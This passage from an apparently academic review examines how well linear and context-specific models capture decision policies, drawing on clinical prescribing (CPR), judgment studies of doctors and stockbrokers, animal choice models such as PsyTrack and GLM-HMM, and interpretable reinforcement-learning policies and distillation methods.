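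A model can predict treatment accurately and still explain it incorrectly. Suppose one doctor starts a five-day course and completes it regardless of new results. Another reassesses the patient every morning and continues because of an infection that the seven measurements don't capture. Both doctors prescribe long runs of antibiotics, and CPR would give both a high intercept after a day of treatment, but yesterday's prescription is a reason for today's only for the first doctor.

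To separate such cases, de Haan and colleagues change one input and ask the expert what to do. A researcher could show doctors the same chart with and without a prescription on the previous day. A simpler check on the model would be to shuffle the previous day's prescriptions among the test patients. This would show how much of CPR's 0.82 depends on those prescriptions, though not whether doctors rely on them too. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports a similar test, in which replacing the previous action with random noise at test time made standard imitators perform drastically worse.

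### Persistence as a fact about care

CPR can be defended against the charge that it merely repeats the last treatment, because doctors often have good reasons to continue a treatment. *Pragmatic Policy Development* points out that there is usually no need to change a drug that works. In such cases the previous prescription is part of the reason for the next one, unlike the brake light in the driving example, so a model that ignored it would describe doctors' decisions badly.

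The repetition is also easy to see in CPR's intercept, whereas a recurrent network may predict the same repetition without showing it where a reader could find it.

But a single fixed coefficient on yesterday's prescription can describe repetition without local models. CPR's more distinctive findings concern the coefficients on creatinine, potassium and temperature, which should matter most when doctors decide whether to start or stop prescribing. By the estimate above, such changes make up only about 10% to 18% of decisions, and Deuschel and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

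## Laboratory studies of human and animal decisions

Unlike hospital records, an experiment lets the researcher choose the cases, vary two findings independently even if they usually occur together in patients, show the same case twice to test the judge's consistency, and know exactly what information the judge had. Psychologists have long used such experiments to fit an equation to each judge's decisions. Neuroscientists now fit similar equations to long runs of choices by animals, and let the coefficients change during the run.

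### One equation per judge

In the older method, which psychologists call policy capturing, a judge rates many cases, each described by the same few numbers, or cues. A regression of the ratings on the cues gives one coefficient per cue. The same coefficients apply to every case, so the regression is a global linear model of that judge's ratings.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two people who judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information, then judged the same profiles again several days later. The best weighted sum of the cues correlated 0.948 with the first judge's ratings and 0.829 with the second's. No model can fully predict a judge who rates the same profile differently on different days, so Hoffman divided each correlation by the square root of the agreement between the judge's two sets of ratings (0.876 for the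 first judge and 0.836 for the second), which gives 1.01 and 0.91. The linear model accounted for all the consistent variation in the first judge's ratings but missed about 18% of it in the second's. Hoffman selected the two as illustrations, so they don't show how common either kind of judge is.

Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. The points agreed well with the fitted weights for the second judge but less well for the first, even though the equation predicted the first judge's ratings almost perfectly.

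In another study, a psychologist whom Hoffman calls D rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained at length how he did it. He said that some scales mattered only in pairs and that scores near the average hardly mattered. Hoffman reports a model built to this description, with two products of scales and a transformation that emphasised extreme scores. Its correlation with D's ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain linear model.

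The complex model included four of the eight scales only as parts of the two products, so it could not give any of them an effect of its own. The comparison is therefore weak support for Hoffman's suggestion that D's thinking was simpler than he believed. A fairer test would have kept all eight scales and added the products.

### Interactions that hardly show in the fit

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports a test of this fairer kind with two stockbrokers. Broker A named the 11 facts he needed at a minimum to recommend a stock, such as its dividend yield and the trend in its earnings. Slovic reduced each fact to two values, such as high or low. All combinations would have made 2,048 companies, so Slovic used a balanced selection of 128. The brokers rated each one on a nine-point scale from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending buying.

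In such a design, a cue's main effect is its average effect over all values of the other cues. An interaction is how much one cue's effect changes with the value of another.

| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by main effects | 72% | 80% |
| Variance explained by interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions as a share of all effects, by size | 27% | 19% |

The last two rows describe the same interactions, but the numbers differ because variance depends on the square of an effect, which makes small effects look even smaller. For example, suppose two cues x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and the rating is 3x₁ + x₁x₂. The coefficient on x₁ doubles between contexts, from 2 when x₂ is −1 to 4 when x₂ is +1, but the interaction accounts for only 1 / (9 + 1), or 10%, of the variance.

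Some of the interactions in Broker A's judgments reversed the effect of a cue. He preferred a high dividend yield when a company's profit margin was falling and a low one when it was rising. His explanation was sensible, but he gave it after Slovic showed him the pattern. He said that a high dividend compensates for poor earnings, whereas a growing company ought to reinvest its money.

With 11 cues there are 55 possible pairs, so a few interactions could look significant by chance. Slovic found six significant interactions for Broker A and five for Broker B. Two pairs of cues interacted in both men, and in almost the same form, which would rarely happen by chance.

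Slovic also summarises a study by Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968), in which radiologists judged from X-ray signs whether gastric ulcers were malignant. Many of the radiologists' judgements involved interactions between signs, but a linear combination of the signs predicted most of the variation in the judgements.

These results bear directly on Contextualized Policy Recovery (CPR), because the brokers and radiologists saw all their cues at once. In CPR, for a given history, one of today's measurements can't change the effect of another. The brokers did let some cues change the effect of others, so a linear model would misdescribe some of their decisions, but it would lose at most about a tenth of the variance that Slovic's model explained.

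The two brokers also show that pooling can hide differences between judges. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings of the same 128 companies had a correlation of only 0.32. Broker A relied more on charts of price and volume, and Broker B more on company accounts. The Brunswik Society (2022) points out that studies of judgements made in real practice often pool the judges, as one study of physicians diagnosing pneumonia did, while studies of individuals mostly use cases on paper. The fitted equations therefore seldom describe one person's judgements in real practice.

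### Why a linear rule fits so much

A linear model can fit well even when the true rule contains nothing but interactions. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, people learned to estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and shade. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, gives the formula that set the values:

value = ij + jk + ik

where i, j and k are the levels of the three features. According to Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, two features had six levels and the third had five. If the levels count up from 1, a one-step rise in a six-level feature adds between 2 and 11 to the value, depending on the other two. A local linear model would report these differences exactly. Yet the plain sum i + j + k has a correlation of 0.97 with the true value over all 180 combinations, because the changes in slope account for only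 5.5% of the variance.

Dawes explains such results with what he calls conditional monotonicity. A rule is conditionally monotone if raising a cue always moves the judgement in the same direction, whatever the values of the other cues. For example, a candidate with better grades looks better at every level of test scores, even if grades matter more at some levels than at others. In computer simulations, Dawes and Rorer found that linear models closely approximated a variety of nonlinear rules with this property. Errors in the cues also make linear models a better approximation. A judge who demands high scores on two tests has a cutoff shaped like a right angle, but if the tests are unreliable, the best boundary between acceptance and rejection is closer to a straight line.

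The antibiotics example, with coefficients of +2 before treatment and −2 after it, isn't conditionally monotone, which is why a pooled linear model had no predictive value there. Local coefficients therefore improve prediction most when a cue's effect changes direction. When the effect changes only in size, as in the ellipse task, a single linear rule can predict nearly as well but describe many individual cases badly.

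Dawes also tested how much the exact weights matter. He drew weights at random 10,000 times for each of five prediction problems, fixing only their signs. The table gives correlations with the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Judge | Linear model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
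| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Dawes writes that random weights beat the judges' models on average. In the table, they beat them for three of the five outcomes and fall slightly short for the other two. Equal weights beat the judges' models for all five.

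Quite different weights can produce similar predictions. In one of Dawes's examples, the correct weights on four uncorrelated cues are 2, 1, −2 and −1, and someone mistakenly uses 1, 2, −1 and −2. The two sets of predictions still correlate at 0.80. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that the fitted weights are the ones a judge uses, even when the cues are uncorrelated.

People don't always use a linear rule. Dracup trained people to sort cases into two groups using two cues. When a linear rule was best, a model with equal weights approximated the decisions of everyone who had learned to use the cues at all. When the correlation between the cues differed greatly between the groups, the best rule included squares and products of the cues, and people seemed to adopt some nonlinear terms. A study may therefore find linear judgements because a nonlinear rule would not have worked better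 on its task.

### When the model beats the judge

The first row of Dawes's table comes from Goldberg's study, in which 29 clinical psychologists judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's ratings and compared both with the patients' diagnoses. The model was more accurate for 86% of the clinicians. Even when fitted to only a tenth of the cases, the models were more accurate than their clinicians on the remaining cases 72% of the time.

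Goldberg's analysis uses the lens model, a framework that, as *Clinical Judgment Analysis* explains, lets researchers compare the weights of different doctors with each other and with the correct ones. It splits a judge's accuracy into a linear and a nonlinear part:

accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well a linear model of the cues predicts the true diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well another predicts the judge's diagnosis. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and C is the correlation between their residuals. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The linear part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the nonlinear part is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Their sum matches the clinician's accuracy of 0.28 to within rounding.

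The linear model of the clinician loses the 0.05 because it discards some valid information, but it applies the same weights every time. This consistency makes it more accurate than the clinician, with an accuracy of G × Rₑ = 0.31. An Rₛ of 0.77 means that the linear model explained only about 59% of the variance in a typical clinician's ratings.

Goldberg's average of all 29 clinicians' ratings supports this reading. Averaging cancels most of the inconsistency, and the average rating had an accuracy of 0.35. A linear model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. The model had little noise left to remove, so it could no longer make up for the nonlinear information it left out.

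A later reanalysis of the same ratings, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, found that this information may include the scatter of a patient's profile, meaning how widely the scores differ from one another. Models that include scatter fit the ratings better than the linear model did. With equal weights, a linear model gives the same prediction for a patient who scores 60 on two scales and one who scores 40 and 80, but a clinician may find the uneven profile more worrying. The reanalysis attributes earlier failures to detect nonlinearity to a lack of good nonlinear models. The same problem may arise whenever researchers test a linear model against only one alternative, as with psychologist D.

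### Paramorphic models

Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. The formula for calcium carbonate correctly describes both calcite and aragonite, but their crystals differ. Similarly, an equation may predict a person's judgements without describing the process behind them. In Hoffman's example, a judge's ratings follow X + Y. For positive cues, the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY gives the same ratings, so no set of ratings could show which calculation the judge performed.

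A weighted sum can reproduce the decisions of a step-by-step rule. In an invented example, a doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug using three findings, A, B and C. If A is present, the doctor prescribes. Otherwise the doctor checks B, stops without prescribing if it is absent, and if it is present, prescribes only if C is also present. The weighted sum 2A + B + C, with a cutoff of 1.5, gives the same decision in all eight possible cases.

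Under the step-by-step rule, the doctor never looks at B or C when A is present, whereas under the weighted sum the doctor uses all three findings every time. Even a perfectly controlled experiment can't distinguish the two descriptions from decisions alone, but a researcher could do so by covering the findings and recording which ones the doctor uncovers.

Psychologists call very short rules of this kind "fast and frugal". Dhami and Harries (2001) used one to describe clinical judgements. A doctor can check such a rule against memory more easily than a set of coefficients, but a good fit is no stronger evidence that the rule describes the doctor's thinking than that the coefficients do.

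Kleinmuntz studied the decision process more directly. As Slovic reports, Kleinmuntz asked clinical psychologists and neurologists to think aloud while making diagnoses, then turned the recordings into computer programs. The programs were complex trees of successive questions, not weighted sums. Slovic could not say whether other researchers found little complexity because judges are simple or because the researchers' methods missed it. Spoken accounts can also mislead, since the judges in Hoffman's and Slovic's studies differed in how well they could describe their own weights.

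Paramorphic models are enough for many purposes. A hospital that wants to forecast demand for a drug doesn't need to know the order in which its doctors read a chart. But the CPR paper makes claims about what doctors look for before and after starting treatment, and those claims need evidence beyond the accuracy of predicted prescriptions.

### Coefficients that drift

Policy capturing assumes that the judge uses the same weights from the first case to the last. This is implausible in many animal experiments, where a rat or mouse makes hundreds of choices between left and right in a session and may be learning, getting tired or losing interest.

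PsyTrack, a method from Roy and colleagues (2021), gives every trial its own coefficients and ties neighbouring trials together:

log-odds of choosing right on trial t = w₁ₜx₁ₜ + w₂ₜx₂ₜ + …

wⱼ,ₜ₊₁ = wⱼₜ + εⱼₜ, where εⱼₜ is random with mean 0 and variance σⱼ²

If σⱼ is zero, coefficient j stays fixed, and if every σⱼ is zero, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. With σⱼ = 0.05, a coefficient typically moves by about 0.05 × √400 = 1 over 400 trials.

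*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* shows a typical set of inputs: the current stimulus, the subject's previous choice, the side that was correct on the previous trial, and a bias towards one side. A positive weight on the previous choice means the subject tends to repeat its last choice. A positive weight on the previously correct side means the subject stays with its last choice after a success and switches after a failure. Plotting the weights against the trial number shows when the subject begins to rely on the stimulus instead of these habits.

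Letting the bias drift can prevent a mistaken conclusion about habits. Suppose an animal chooses right 90% of the time in the first half of a session and 10% of the time in the second half, with every choice independent of the one before. It will repeat its previous choice on 82% of trials, and a regression with fixed weights would assign the previous choice a strong influence that it doesn't have.

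The context in PsyTrack is the position in the sequence. The fitted curves show when the weights changed but not why. They are also of little use for forecasting, because the best forecast of a randomly drifting weight is its latest value. The claim behind CPR is stronger, since its encoder has to predict from a patient's history how the weights will differ the next day.

### A few rules with switches between them

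The GLM-HMM replaces the drift with a small number of fixed rules. The name combines the generalized linear model, here a logistic regression, with the hidden Markov model. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) used it for mice. On each trial the animal is in one of K hidden states, and each state has its own coefficients:

log-odds of choosing right in state k = wₖ · xₜ

probability of moving from state k to state j before the next trial = Aₖⱼ

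In the version from *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, the inputs are the difference between the number of cues on the right and on the left, the previous choice, the previous reward, a constant bias, and whether a laser was on. The experimenters controlled the laser, which they used to inhibit pathways in the brain, so its coefficient measures the effect of an experimental intervention, as few coefficients fitted to hospital records do.

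Researchers cannot observe the states directly, so they use the model to infer them from the choices. For example, a hypothetical mouse might have an attentive state, where the log-odds of choosing right are 4x, and an inattentive state, where they are 1 + 0.5x. The mouse stays in its current state with probability 0.95, so each state lasts 20 trials on average. The two states are equally likely before a trial in which the stimulus is clearly on the right (x = 1), but the mouse chooses left. An attentive mouse would do this 1.8% of the time and an inattentive one 18.2% of the time, so the probability that the mouse was attentive falls from 0.50 to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.182) = 0.09. The probability that it will be attentive on the next trial is 0.13, because it may switch states.

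These probabilities have a similar role to the mixing weights in the dictionary version of Al-Shedivat and colleagues' networks, since both models describe a decision as a mixture of a few readable rules. But the GLM-HMM mixes the rules' probabilities rather than their coefficients, so its predictions, like the pooled decisions of several doctors, need not be linear in log-odds. If a mouse is equally likely to guess or to follow the log-odds 4x, the probability of choosing right is 0.74 at x = 1 and only 0.75 at x = 2. A single logistic model can't level off in this way, even if it receives the whole history.

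More states always allow a closer fit to the training data, so K has to be chosen using other data. *Striatal pathways* held out about a fifth of the sessions at a time and compared how well models with different numbers of states predicted them. Holding out whole sessions is sensible because neighbouring trials usually share a state, so holding out single trials would make the test too easy. A model with K = 1 is a single fixed rule, so the same procedure can test whether switching between rules is needed.

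#### What the states look like

In *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, a three-state model gave similar results for the two animals examined closely. The states differed mainly in the coefficient on the stimulus, and the rats were more accurate in states where it was higher. The paper interprets the states as levels of engagement with the task. The rats essentially followed one rule and varied how strongly they weighted the stimulus, rather than using three unrelated strategies.

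*Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* found that mice also switched between several performance states, whether they were sorting sounds or visual patterns. The researchers wanted mice that ranged from drowsy to highly aroused, so they used long sessions, a running wheel and pauses of about five seconds between trials. This design encouraged switching, so the results don't show how often animals switch in tasks that hold their attention better.

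Some evidence for the states comes from data other than the choices. According to *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, researchers have used the GLM-HMM to show that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states, and others have used it to describe courtship in flies. If a state inferred from behaviour also predicts which circuit a mouse relies on, it is probably more than a convenient summary of the data. CPR's clusters have no comparable support, but they are simpler in that yesterday's prescription almost completely determines which cluster a patient is in.

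#### Two processes behind the same coefficient

*Diurnal rhythms of choice* also fitted a second model to the same rats. This model keeps the hidden states but replaces the logistic rule with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches the bound for one of the two choices. The two models identified similar states and predicted the choices about equally well.

A short calculation shows why choices may not separate them. Let the evidence start halfway between bounds at +a and −a, with a noise variance of 1 per unit of time, and let it drift at a rate of kx for a stimulus x. The log-odds of reaching the upper bound first are then exactly

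2akx

This is a logistic regression with a coefficient of 2ak. A rat with a = 1 and k = 1 has a coefficient of 2, and so does a rat with a = 0.5 and k = 2. The first rat takes in evidence more slowly and waits for more of it before choosing. At x = 1 both choose correctly 88% of the time, but the first takes four times as long on average. Response times can therefore distinguish the two animals, while a logistic regression on their choices gives the same coefficient for both. Hoffman's paramorphic problem thus remains even when each state's coefficients are exactly right.

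### Very small recurrent networks

In many experiments the subject has to learn which option pays. The usual cognitive models for such tasks keep a running value v for each option and update it after a reward r:

new v = v + α(r − v) = (1 − α)v + αr

The learning rate α is the coefficient on the latest reward, and the classical models normally keep it constant. If the current value estimate v is 0.5 and α is 0.3, a reward of 1 raises v to 0.65.

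Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used a network to learn the update rule instead. Their networks often have only one to four hidden units, whereas CPR uses 32 for antibiotics. Across six reward-learning tasks and eight datasets from animals and humans, these networks predicted individual subjects' choices better than the classical models did. A person in an experiment may make only a few hundred choices, which is little data for a network, so the researchers drew on many participants' data through distillation, in which a small network learns from another model's predictions.

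Because the network is small, a reader can see its whole mechanism. Each trial has four possible events, since the subject chooses one of two options and is either rewarded or not. With a single hidden unit, four curves, one per event, describe the network's entire memory by showing the new hidden value for every old one. A table of coefficients for every history would contain the same information but be much harder to read. In CPR, the step from the history to the coefficients is opaque partly because the encoder is large.

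The researchers used these plots to identify strategies that the classical models leave out. In some strategies, the learning rate depended on the subject's current state, so the coefficient on the latest reward varied with the history, as it would in a context-specific linear model. But the network's curves also show how the coefficient varies, so the description is global. These plots become harder to read with each added unit, and a day in hospital involves many more possible events than a choice between two levers.

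### Which form fits which task

When experts rate separate cases from a fixed list of facts, one linear equation per judge is a good first approximation of their ratings. It captured 72% and 80% of the variance in the brokers' ratings, and interactions added 7% and 5%. This supports CPR's use of a weighted sum of current measurements. It provides no evidence on whether the weights depend on the history, because the cases were unrelated and the judges had no earlier decisions to build on.

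In long perceptual sessions, a model that switches between a few rules describes the choices of rats and mice better than one with constant weights. The rules often differ in how strongly the animal responds to the stimulus. When subjects learn from rewards, the best-supported description is a compact rule for updating a hidden state. This rule can be more flexible than the classical models and still be readable as a whole.

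The evidence is weaker on whether weights switch abruptly or drift, because each model tends to fit the kind of change it assumes. In PsyTrack, a change of Δ in one coefficient between two trials lowers the log-probability of the fitted path by Δ² / (2σ²). With σ = 0.05, a sudden jump of 2 lowers it by 800, while the same change spread evenly over 100 trials lowers it by only 8. PsyTrack will therefore tend to fit a gradual change where an animal switched abruptly, and a GLM-HMM with three states has to represent gradual learning as steps. The rat comparison in *Diurnal rhythms of choice* doesn't resolve this question, since both of its models assume discrete states. Fitting PsyTrack and a GLM-HMM to the same animals would help if the test included trials just after a suspected switch, where their predictions differ most.

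## Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a computer agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. The return is the total reward from one run.

Researchers can query a trained agent in any state, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a doctor or a mouse. They can therefore measure an explanation's fidelity directly, and they can run a simple policy in the agent's place to see how well it does. In most of the tasks below, the agent observes everything relevant about its situation, so its policy needs only the current state. A local explanation then covers a region of states instead of one patient's history.

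### One linear rule

Linear-quadratic control is a classic engineering problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the penalties are quadratic. The best policy for it is linear. Suppose a cart is at distance s from its target, and action a changes that distance to s + a. Each step has a penalty of s² + a², and the final penalty is the square of the remaining distance.

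With one action left, the controller has to minimise a² + (s + a)², so the best action is −0.5s. The remaining cost, including s² for the current distance, is then 1.5s². With two actions left, the controller minimises a² + 1.5(s + a)², which gives −0.6s. Continuing backwards gives

aₜ = −Kₜsₜ, with Kₜ = Pₜ₊₁ / (1 + Pₜ₊₁) and Pₜ = 1 + Kₜ

where P starts at 1 at the end of the task. The gain K is 0.5 with one action left, then 0.6, 0.615 and 0.618, after which it hardly changes. It depends on the time remaining but never on the cart's position, so this is a context-specific linear model with time as the context. A reader can also learn the whole schedule of gains at a glance.

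Solving for K in this way requires knowing the system's dynamics. Mania, Guy and Recht found a nearly optimal controller for a linear-quadratic problem without that knowledge, by trying random changes to the coefficients (*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, 2018).

Linear policies can make simulated robots walk, even though a walking robot is not a linear system. The forces on it change abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies that set each motor by a fixed weighted sum of the robot's joint positions, speeds and other readings. They compared the returns with published results for neural networks.

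| Simulated robot | Linear policy | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,482 |

The linear policy did much better than the network on the swimmer task and came within 14% of it on every other task. The conference version of Mania and colleagues' paper, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, reports a linear humanoid policy with an average return above 11,500, the highest published at the time. Their algorithm runs two versions of the policy, one with a random change added to the coefficients and one with the same change subtracted, then moves the coefficients towards the version with the higher return. Across a hundred random seeds, it usually succeeded, but returns varied widely and some runs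 ended in poor gaits.

These tasks were easier than they looked because, as Rajeswaran and colleagues point out, each run began in nearly the same position, so the agents needed to work only in a narrow range of states. The walker walked well if it started upright and close to its usual stride, but it fell after a small push and couldn't get up. The policy used the same coefficients in every state but was useful only near one repeated movement.

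Rajeswaran and colleagues also ran a test in which the walker sometimes started lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than a neural network. The best policy in this test applied a linear rule to 500 random sine waves computed from the walker's readings. A reader would learn little from the coefficients of those sine waves, even though the rule is linear.

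### Linear rules that change during a movement

More recent work lets the coefficients change over time, as in linear-quadratic control. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, trained simulated humanoids to imitate recorded movements such as walking, backflips and table tennis footwork. At each moment, a neural network receives the pose that the recording prescribes and produces a matrix of coefficients K and an offset k. The target joint angles are then

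aₜ = Kₜsₜ + kₜ + âₜ

where s is the humanoid's actual state and â contains the joint angles in the recording.

The network never receives the actual state, just as the encoder in Contextualized Policy Recovery (CPR) never receives today's measurements. The matrix K therefore gives the exact effect of each part of the state on each joint. Xie and colleagues penalized large effects during training because very sensitive policies make robots jitter. Computing this penalty for an ordinary network made each training round about 1.5 times slower. Here the effects are the entries of K, so the penalty adds almost no training time.

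The restriction did not clearly harm performance. The linear policies learned walking, backflips and footwork faster than ordinary networks did. They were also smoother on footwork, with 1.3% of their control signal's energy above 10 hertz, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network trained with the same penalty. On the backflip they were less smooth, with 8.7% above 10 hertz compared with 4.0% for the ordinary network. Xie and colleagues also controlled a real four-legged robot using a list of matrices computed in advance, so the robot didn't need the neural network while moving.

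Linear rules work here partly because the humanoid stays close to the recorded movement, and a smooth policy is nearly linear over small deviations. Each rule is valid only briefly. The walking policy still worked when its matrix changed ten times a second, but the policies for the humanoid's other movements failed below 30 changes a second.

The matrices are also large. The humanoid has 28 joints, and its state includes the angle and speed of each, so every matrix has at least 28 × 56 = 1,568 coefficients. Xie and colleagues found that much simpler matrices were often enough. For walking, replacing each matrix with one that used only 14 weighted sums of the state did not reduce performance. With two sums, the humanoid still walked, but less well. The backflip needed 20 sums.

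### A few linear pieces

An agent without a recording to follow must determine for itself when to change rules. Ordinary ReLU networks change rules constantly because each of their many regions has its own linear formula, as Cohan, Kim and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, Wabartha and Pineau (2024) counted about 950 different formulas in a 1,000-step run of a simulated cheetah. Their own model, the HyperCombinator, has a fixed number of formulas, such as 8 or 64.

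The HyperCombinator has two parts. A neural network takes the current state x and gives each linear rule a score. The rule with the highest score then sets the action:

action = tanh( b + θₖ · x ), where k is the rule with the highest score

The function tanh keeps the action between −1 and 1. Each rule has its own coefficients θₖ, but all rules share the offset b. The agent uses only one rule at a time, so a reader who knows which rule is active can calculate the action exactly.

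Training the selector is difficult because a slight change in a score usually doesn't change which rule is selected, so the gradient is usually zero. Wabartha and Pineau therefore calculate the gradients as if the choice varied smoothly with the scores. Because the selector might otherwise use one rule for everything, they also add random noise to the scores during training updates so that other rules are sometimes selected, and reward the selector for using the rules evenly.

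The experiments covered 23 simulated control tasks, with returns scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The model's average return over the middle half of the runs was 0.81 with 8 rules and 0.85 with 64, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network. The model was at most 3% worse than the network on 57% of the tasks with 8 rules and on 78% with 64.

On a walking task, four rules were enough for an average return above 900 out of 1,000. Returns tended to rise with the number of rules up to 128, where they approached the ordinary network's, and fell at 256. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that it may be hard to learn how to combine so many rules. In the cheetah task and three humanoid tasks, the ordinary network matched or overtook the HyperCombinator when training lasted five times as long. With 64 rules, the agent did well in all four mazes, but with 8 it reliably solved only the simplest.

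Such a curve would help answer the question about CPR. Al-Shedivat and colleagues' dictionary models already limit the number of coefficient patterns, so an analyst could fit them to the antibiotics data with two, four and eight patterns and see where the predictions stop improving.

With so few rules, a person can read all of them. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the state has five features and the agent has one action, so eight rules have only 40 coefficients and a shared offset. Two of the eight rules were almost identical. Another, which the agent used mainly for balancing, had a negative coefficient on the cart's speed. If the cart moves right, the pole tips left, and this rule pushes the cart back to the left.

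The selector is opaque, and it can use speed to choose a rule whose coefficient for speed is zero, so a reader could wrongly conclude that speed doesn't matter. CPR avoids this problem for today's measurements, but unlike the HyperCombinator, it can't represent a doctor who treats when exactly one of today's two findings is present.

Wabartha and Pineau compare their model with an earlier one, the linear model tree that Liu, Schulte and colleagues introduced in 2018. Each leaf of the tree has linear formulas that predict the value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it. To explain why the agent chose an action, the reader has to compare that action's formula with the others. The reader can see how the tree selects the formulas, but the analyst fits the tree to an already trained agent, so it may not match the agent everywhere.

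### Copying an agent into a simpler policy

Fitting a simple policy to a trained agent is called distillation. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distils an agent into a single decision tree. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that such trees are easier to read and to verify formally.

A decision tree that copies the agent imperfectly soon reaches states that the agent would have avoided, and the tree's training data has no examples of these states. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reached, and adds these examples to the training data. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward.

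Distillation can still produce an unusable policy, even when the average error is low. Wabartha and Pineau trained small networks with 32 hidden units to copy an expert cheetah policy, using a million states labelled with the expert's actions. The errors shrank during training, but none of the copies ran acceptably, even after extra training on states they had reached themselves. Networks with only four hidden units, trained directly on the reward, had returns of about 385 to 429, far above those of the copies. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the copies made their errors in a few crucial states. Other distillation methods might have worked better.

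*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* uses many linear policies, each for one region of the state space, instead of one tree. It starts with a single region, adds a new one where the linear policy's error grows too large, and merges neighbouring regions whose coefficients are similar. In a navigation task with a pit in the middle, the best distilled policy had 13 regions. The median return over all the distilled policies was 15.4, compared with 17.0 for the original agent. But about 14% of their runs had unusually low returns, averaging −8, mostly because the policies failed to avoid the pit. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, a distilled policy with 32 regions matched the agent's average return of 93.5.

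Both tasks have only two state variables. With many variables, the nearest reference point becomes less meaningful. The formulas are easy to read, but even in two dimensions a reader has to compare all the points to work out where a region ends.

At the other extreme, *ReShap* (2026) describes a lunar lander's policy with logistic-regression boundaries. One of them lies where this sum is zero:

0.137 + 3.54x + 6.66y − 3.27vₓ + 37.1v_y − 4.07θ − 3.52ω + 6.20c_L + 4.52c_R

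Here x and y give the lander's position, vₓ and v_y its horizontal and vertical speed, θ its tilt and ω its rate of rotation, while c_L and c_R show whether each leg is touching the ground. One unit of vertical speed counts as much as 5.6 units of height. The formula covers every state, so a reader doesn't need a list of regions. However, the formula is useful only if the lander's actions change near this boundary.

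A single fidelity score can hide failures on rare actions, just as an average over all decisions can hide errors on treatment switches. Veronese and colleagues extract logical rules from trained agents and measure how well the rules match the agents' behaviour for each action separately.

### How far a local explanation reaches

Distillation always risks a mismatch between the copy and the agent. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this by searching the agent's own decisions. It applies to agents that always take the same action in the same state, when each state consists of a few separate variables. For one decision, it finds the connected region of states where the action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that would change the action.

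The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus one for every categorical variable that differs. The search starts from the state in question and checks all states one step away. If the agent takes the same action in one of them, that state joins the region and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the search records the state as part of the border and goes no further in that direction. The closest border states show the smallest changes that alter the decision.

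In a game where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, the state consists of the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Elashkin and Grumberg compared an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained agent:

| Training | Passenger is at the taxi | Taxi has to drive to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| None | drives into a wall, 9 states | – |
| Half | picks up the passenger, 3 states | drives the wrong way, 1 state |
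| Full | picks up the passenger, 3 states | drives south, 125 states |

The size of a region shows how many states an explanation of one decision applies to. "The taxi drives south" is true of 125 states, a quarter of the 500 in the game, so a person who learns it can predict the agent's action in many other situations. "The taxi picks up the passenger" is true of only three connected states, which differ only in the destination. Such a small region is expected, because the taxi can't pick up a passenger who is somewhere else.

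A larger region is not always better. The untrained agent chose to drive into a wall throughout a region of nine states. In another game, an agent moved forward throughout a region of 16 states in one case and only two in another. Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the second case as a fragile decision, because almost any change made the agent turn.

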